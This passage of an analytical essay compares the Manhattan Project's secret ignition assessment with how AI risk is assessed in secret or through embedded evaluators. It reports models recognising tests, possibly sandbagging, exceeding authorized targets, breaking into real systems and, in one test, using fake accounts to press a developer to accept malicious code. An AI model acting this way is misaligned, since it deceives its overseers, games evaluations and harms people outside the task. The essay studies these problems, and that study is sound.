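None of this makes METR's conclusion wrong. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarizes it, also found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But such a conclusion soon goes out of date. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic had to make the argument again for each new group of models.

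### A subject that may recognize the test

Measuring nitrogen fusion does not change its rate, but a language model may behave differently if its instructions contain clues that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". It weakens an assessment because developers infer how a model will behave in use largely from how it behaves in tests.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the difficulty. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. In that test, Astra never did so, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time.

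That improvement is impressive only if the test measured ordinary behaviour, and it may not have. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from its own tests when Astra was reasoning at length, according to Forkast. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted in Transformer. Six days after publishing *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

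The 41.1% is enough to spoil the evidence because it includes only the awareness that evaluators could detect. The true share could be much higher, and the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on that unknown number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a misaligned model misbehaves in 20% of the tests it mistakes for real use. If it mistakes 59 out of 100 tests for real use, it has only about one chance in 500,000 of behaving well in all of them, so a clean record would be excellent evidence of alignment. If it makes that mistake in only five, the chance is about one in three.

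The same problem affects measurements of what a model can do, because a model might perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI wrote of Astra that if it tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This is not evidence that Astra did try, but it means that the argument from limited abilities, which METR relied on most, partly shares the weakness of the argument from good behaviour. LA-602's two arguments had different weak points, so a mistake in one did not undermine the other. But a model that recognized tests and wanted to mislead its developers could appear both safer and less capable than it was.

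Competent assessors can explain the same behaviour differently. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could have been improved training or awareness of being tested, and only improved training would give a reason to expect good behaviour outside the test.

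Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had accidentally connected them to the internet. Believing that something is a test does not always make a model more careful.

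Tests remain useful despite evaluation awareness, because a failure is still informative. In its March review, METR treated this awareness as a reason for less confidence in Anthropic's alignment assessment but did not reject the overall conclusion. However, safety arguments depend mostly on tests in which nothing went wrong, and evaluation awareness makes those results weaker evidence.

### The same question for every new model

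The physicists had to answer one question about air, and LA-602 covered every temperature, so in principle its main argument never needed repeating. AI developers have to assess a series of increasingly capable systems, and some of the evidence about one system goes out of date when the next arrives. METR's review of the misalignment argument, published on October 20, 2026, covered the models that Anthropic had in mid-July.

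Engels and colleagues give a formula for this situation. If each new system brings the same separate probability p of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after k systems is

(1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 10%, that chance falls below one half at the seventh system. With p at three in a million, it would take about 231,000 systems. They call the time until the chance reaches one half the "control half-life". It also depends on how often developers create a new risk, so regulators could lengthen it by making new systems less frequent, even if nobody could make each one safer.

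The formula probably exaggerates how independent the risks are. If every company uses similar training methods, those methods may work for all the systems or fail for all of them beyond some level of ability. A good record would then be some evidence that the methods work, just as one safe test of a bomb made the next test of the same design more predictable. But a more capable model is like a bigger bomb, and the record of earlier models is least informative about how it differs from them.

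A stronger system can also make the evidence harder to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. The theorists at Berkeley also began with uncertain numbers, but they could calculate how much each one mattered.

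### When a bad answer is expensive

The bomb project's leaders never had to face an alarming answer about ignition. An AI company that found severe misalignment might have to retrain a model, postpone a release and lose customers to a competitor. Axios notes that shareholders and investors are pressing the leading companies to build quickly, and that stock market listings could increase the pressure.

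Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He was then about to join METR, so he was hardly neutral, but he had seen the pressure firsthand at Anthropic.

The companies have sometimes accepted such costs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who scrutinizes AI companies. Amodei gave examples of Anthropic's costly decisions, including delaying Mythos, applying strict filters against biological misuse, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions Amodei listed were expensive,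 but he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

Incentives can sway a judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous. Another item on Calvin's list was a letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security but also two alignment faults: the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Both accounts fit the basic facts, but the first was less damaging to Anthropic.

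The Manhattan Project's leaders accepted Segrè's findings about plutonium even though acting on them was expensive, but his measurements were indisputable, and ignoring them would have produced a bomb that did not work. A misaligned model, however, can work very well and earn a lot of money until it is in a situation where its aims matter.

AI developers, like the physicists, have a personal interest in avoiding a catastrophe, since they would die in it too. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, and this interest may be one reason why. It protects less against smaller harms, which can fall on people who had no part in the work, such as the ranchers downwind of Trinity or the software developer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive during a test.

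### Failures small enough to learn from

In one respect, AI developers are much better placed than the Manhattan Project's physicists. They can test weak models before strong ones, keep them in restricted settings, and study what goes wrong, whereas the physicists could not ignite a small part of the atmosphere to see what would happen.

After finding three of the break-ins in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of these, selected by an automatic first stage, and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. The first search shows how easily assessors can miss something, and the second relied on the same family of models that was under investigation. Still, these searches provide evidence from smaller failures, which the physicists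 of 1945 did not have for ignition.

Some researchers expect misalignment to emerge gradually, with models showing bad tendencies while they are still too weak to do irreparable harm, and developers learning to correct those tendencies one generation at a time. A series of systems would then be an advantage, because each one would provide evidence about the next. OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident is an example of how this could work. The company found a failure, built a way to measure it, and reported that the next model no longer showed it.

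The main objection is that the change may not be gradual. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face partly through luck. Mowshowitz traces people's opinions of Anthropic to the same disagreement. Those who think the problems are hard but solvable with the company's methods view it favorably. If those methods can't solve them, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

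The start-up of the Oak Ridge reactor is in some ways a better comparison than Trinity, because the crew could add uranium gradually. AI developers also proceed in steps, and small failures can warn them of danger, as a rising neutron count does for a reactor crew. But counting a reactor's neutrons doesn't change how many it emits, whereas a model may behave better because it is being tested. When a model's rate of misbehaviour falls from 48% to zero, its developers still have to find out whether it has become safer or has learned to recognize the test.

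## How far does the case weaken pessimism about classified assessment?

The case weakens pessimism about classified assessment only slightly. The physicists' success disproves the claim that nobody can assess a catastrophic risk soundly in secret. It hardly affects the claim that secrecy makes mistakes more likely, because most pessimists would have expected good physicists to get this question right. It also doesn't support withholding information from colleagues, since the people who settled the question could talk freely with one another.

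### The argument against training AGI in secret

In a 2025 essay for AI Futures Project, which he heads, Daniel Kokotajlo argues against training artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He guessed that AI companies were then announcing new abilities three to nine months after achieving them, and predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to stay silent for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown by the government. He notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding.

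In his forecast, a few dozen people would judge whether the system was trustworthy and report to a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials, who would decide which worries to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak.

Kokotajlo worries most about faults that lead an AI system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once the system had broad access and authority, a single such fault could be catastrophic. He points out that SpaceX's new rockets still blow up even though its engineers have well-understood physics and detailed simulations. AI developers have no comparable laws linking how they train a system to the goals it ends up with. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

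Even an aligned system would leave those few people with enormous power. They could use it to take over the government, or they might cling to it for a pettier reason, such as fear of being tried for earlier recklessness.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was the greater danger, because it would intensify the race to build AGI. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out what was happening. The Soviet Union likewise found out about the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret even from Congress.

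Kokotajlo now proposes a middle course. Developers would keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, away from terrorists. But they would publish test scores for their best internal systems and a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Employees could criticize the safety case in public, and at least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases and looking for misalignment.

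How much the extra brainpower would help depends on how hard the faults are to find. The Berkeley group had nine members, fewer than Kokotajlo's few dozen, and nine were enough. Some invented figures show why the same number might not be enough for AI. If each person has a 30% chance of noticing a mistake, nine people will catch it 96% of the time. If the fault is so well hidden that each person has only a 1% chance, thirty people will catch it 26% of the time and 300 will catch it 95% of the time. (This assumes that people search independently. Outsiders would also add little if the decisive evidence stayed inside the company.)

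A project might use AI systems as extra reviewers, so the number of people would matter less. But the safety case would then partly depend on systems whose trustworthiness was in question.

Kokotajlo's remedy is more convincing for mistakes than for the concentration of power. In reply to the AI Futures Project essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that power will belong to whoever chooses the system's goals. Publicity would not let humanity as a whole choose them, the commenter argues, because the government might take over and nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of billions of people. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, though he hopes a wider range of people would influence them.

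Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object to secrecy mainly because it would lose the public's trust. They want a national AI programme to resemble Apollo, the public and civilian effort to reach the Moon. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but it lost public trust through its association with weapons and fears about radiation. Even a perfectly accurate secret assessment would not answer this objection, because the public would have little reason to believe it. But openness did not make Apollo safe. A fire killed three of its astronauts during a ground test in 1967.

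### What would a closed project do about safety?

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast in *The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, but he also argues that it is the best of several bad options.

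Some of his reasons concern safety. If China stole the weights from a poorly guarded American company, everyone's safety would depend on China's precautions, however careful the company had been. Competing companies might also rush, whereas a combined project with a lead over its rivals could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. He also wants a chain of command that can handle hard decisions quickly. In his example, a system's alignment tests look ambiguous and its developers are considering a three-month delay, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

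These are reasons to think a closed project might be better at acting on a warning or keeping a dangerous system out of careless hands, but not reasons to think its assessment would be accurate. Aschenbrenner doesn't say who would check the safety argument, and he writes in Situational Awareness that he is "not confident" a government project would handle such dilemmas competently. He also doesn't want to repeat all of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. He thinks Congress should know about the AI project, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

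We can learn little about Aschenbrenner's dilemma from the ignition case, because the physicists had a clear answer. Nobody had to weigh an ambiguous calculation against alarming news about the enemy.

For a detailed plan of safety review, a better source is Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, and asks how to reduce the danger if it does. Her main proposals are:

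- Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to stop the project. A supermajority of the board would have to accept a safety case before the project trained a large model, moved to the next stage of training, used the model internally or gave it new permissions.
- A risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each of these points, separately from the people responsible for reducing it. Auditors would look for weaknesses in the safety work.
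- Even junior technical staff could halt a training run immediately, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.
- Employees could challenge a safety decision anonymously, through a representative, and appeal if they disagreed with the result.

Under rules like these, somebody would have had to defend the argument about ignition before Trinity to people with the power to say no.

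Hastings-Woodhouse also sees an advantage in a single project, which could set rules for when to stop without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. She also describes a way to publish part of a secret review. The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the law requires those reports to be published within 60 days, minus anything that would endanger national security.

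But she admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and that this may still be true when developers are able to build them. A board that kept to its standard would then have to stop the project, because it couldn't supply the missing science itself.

Hastings-Woodhouse draws a different lesson from atmospheric ignition: a project can calculate a danger correctly and still accept too much of it because its intelligence about rivals is poor. In her account, the Manhattan Project accepted a small risk of ignition partly because its leaders, also judging in secret, had misjudged how close Germany and the Soviet Union were to a bomb.

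### How much should one success count?

A success is strong evidence against pessimists only if they expected a failure. The table uses invented figures to show how much difference this makes. In each row, someone starts out thinking that an optimistic and a pessimistic view of secret assessment are equally likely to be right, then learns that a secret team reached a sound conclusion.

| Question the team faced | Optimist's predicted chance of success | Pessimist's predicted chance of success | Confidence in the optimist after a success |
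|---|---|---|---|
| Physics that existing theory can answer, with a moderate pessimist | 98% | 95% | 51% |
| Physics that existing theory can answer, with an extreme pessimist | 98% | 20% | 83% |
| A messy question with no agreed theory | 80% | 40% | 67% |

If the optimist's and pessimist's views start out equally likely, the final confidence in the optimist's view is the optimist's prediction divided by the sum of the two predictions. In the first row, that is 98 / (98 + 95), or 51%.

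The moderate pessimist thinks that secrecy does most of its harm when a question is hard to settle by calculation. The ignition question was not hard to settle this way, so the physicists' success barely counts against this view. Raising confidence in the optimist's view from 50% to 90% would take 71 such successes in a row, and a single failure would cancel out about 29 of them.

The ignition case is strong evidence against the extreme pessimist's view that secrecy will ruin even straightforward physics, but Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on that view.

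The ignition case can't provide the evidence that would be most useful for AI, which is a secret team's success on a question without an agreed theory (the third row).

Other pessimists expect secret teams to reassure themselves whatever the truth is. The physicists correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, but a team like that would have concluded the same, so only the physicists' reasoning, and not their conclusion, can be evidence against this view.

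LA-602 is some evidence against this pessimism, because it weakens its own case even though outsiders could not read it. People who only wanted reassurance would have had little reason to write it that way. But the report dates from a year after Trinity, when the war was over, so it is weaker evidence of how candid the physicists would have been in July 1945.

### The assessments nobody hears about

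If one failure can cancel 29 successes, hidden failures matter a great deal. People know about the ignition case because the government declassified LA-602 and the story is dramatic. Other secret assessments may still be classified or may never have been written down.

Selective release could make secret assessments look more reliable than they are. Suppose a government has made 40 secret risk assessments, of which 30 were sound and 10 were flawed. It eventually releases 15 of the sound ones but only one of the flawed ones, which are more embarrassing. The public then sees a success rate of 94%, when the true rate is 75%.

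The bias could also run the other way. Officials can't easily hide a mistake when it injures people in public, as the Castle Bravo fallout did, but a sound assessment of a dull problem may stay in an archive because nobody thinks to ask for it. The ignition assessment became famous because of its stakes, so it is somewhat less suspect than a success that an agency chose to advertise. Nobody knows how these effects balance.

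Open science can also look less reliable than secret work simply because its failures are easier to see. Critics can find and count the mistakes in published work, but a flawed secret assessment that happened to do no harm may never come to light.

A similar problem arises within the ignition case. Anyone who judges the physicists' wartime reasoning by LA-602, because they have no earlier document, is probably judging it by the best thing the physicists wrote on the subject.

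A fairer method is to choose a group of assessments, such as every major safety judgment by one organization, before looking at how they turned out. By this method, the Manhattan Project's record looks mixed. The project was right about ignition, but it nearly missed the danger of the uranium stored at Oak Ridge and gave too little weight to fallout from Trinity.

### Secrecy from the public and secrecy between colleagues

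"Secrecy" can mean keeping information from the public or from other people on the same project. The public knew nothing about the ignition problem in 1942, but the theorists at Berkeley could discuss every part of it. Their success is some evidence that a group can reason well without public review, but it isn't evidence that people can reason well without seeing one another's work, and Oak Ridge suggests they often can't.

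The ignition case therefore supports a classified AI project only if its safety researchers can see all the relevant evidence, discuss it with the people building the system and take their concerns to someone with authority.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, predicts in the AI Futures Project essay that companies will divide their staff more strictly as security improves, until only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff know what the newest systems can do. If he is right, the ignition case doesn't count against his pessimism, because the physicists did not work under those conditions.

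Aschenbrenner's project would also put pressure on its researchers. He expects it to protect the weights through extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Vetting mainly keeps outsiders out, but monitoring could also make employees more reluctant to complain. Researchers who could not easily resign would also have less bargaining power than the scientists whom Groves needed for Los Alamos.

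A project that keeps the public out can still let its own people talk, but this is hard to sustain because the more damage a leak could do, the stronger the argument for telling each employee as little as possible. Los Alamos accepted the danger of open discussion among its staff, and Soviet spies benefited. The leaders of an AGI project might not make the same choice if they believed that one stolen file could lose them the race. Hastings-Woodhouse would at least protect the reviewers from such restrictions, by giving her board the same access to people, information and data centres as the contractors who work there.

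### Letting a few outsiders see the evidence

A company that won't publish its evidence can still show it to outsiders and let them report what they think. Anthropic began such an arrangement with METR in October 2026. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It instead offered evaluators deep access and asked them to share their evidence and reasoning.

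Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. But Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what they publish.

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of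 the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That right is valuable because readers at least know where the gaps are. Access also informed METR's disagreement with Anthropic. METR had read a private version of the company's risk report before it publicly questioned whether the models were still below the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning in the same way, though. They have to take most of the best evidence on trust, whereas Bethe's readers in 1946 had to trust him about one important figure.

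Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR deserves so much trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has given METR.

Gyges was writing a month before the access began, and METR later disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence that METR can be independent. The point about authority still stands. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot send its supervisors away.

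Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises an objection that would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" such claims.

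An auditor can check accounts in private because accountants agree on what correct accounts look like. AI researchers don't agree on what makes a safety case sound, so an evaluator's private verdict depends heavily on personal judgment, and other researchers can't learn from the evidence behind it.

### Confirming a danger without describing it

Private checking works better when experts agree on what counts as proof. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries.

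Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had vouched for the discovery two days earlier. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not say which algorithms it affected, and Martin doesn't report whether the agency had checked the mathematics itself. Its confirmation was a second opinion if it had, but added much less if it was relying on the Americans.

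A few experts can settle whether a weakness of this kind is real, because a proof or a working attack is enough to demonstrate it. Showing that an AI system is safe is harder, since evaluators have to rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they haven't tested. The cryptography case is therefore good evidence that people can confirm a danger in secret, but much weaker evidence that they can confirm safety.

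It should also make supporters of openness a little less confident. Cryptographers normally trust a system after many people have tried and failed to break it. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses had always existed, yet years of public research had not exposed them. Powerful new models, not secrecy, helped the two companies succeed, but their success shows how much open review can miss.

Withholding the details caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the National Security Agency urged an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades while joining a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Officials had assured them it was real, but without the names of the algorithms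 involved, they could not work out for themselves which systems to replace first.
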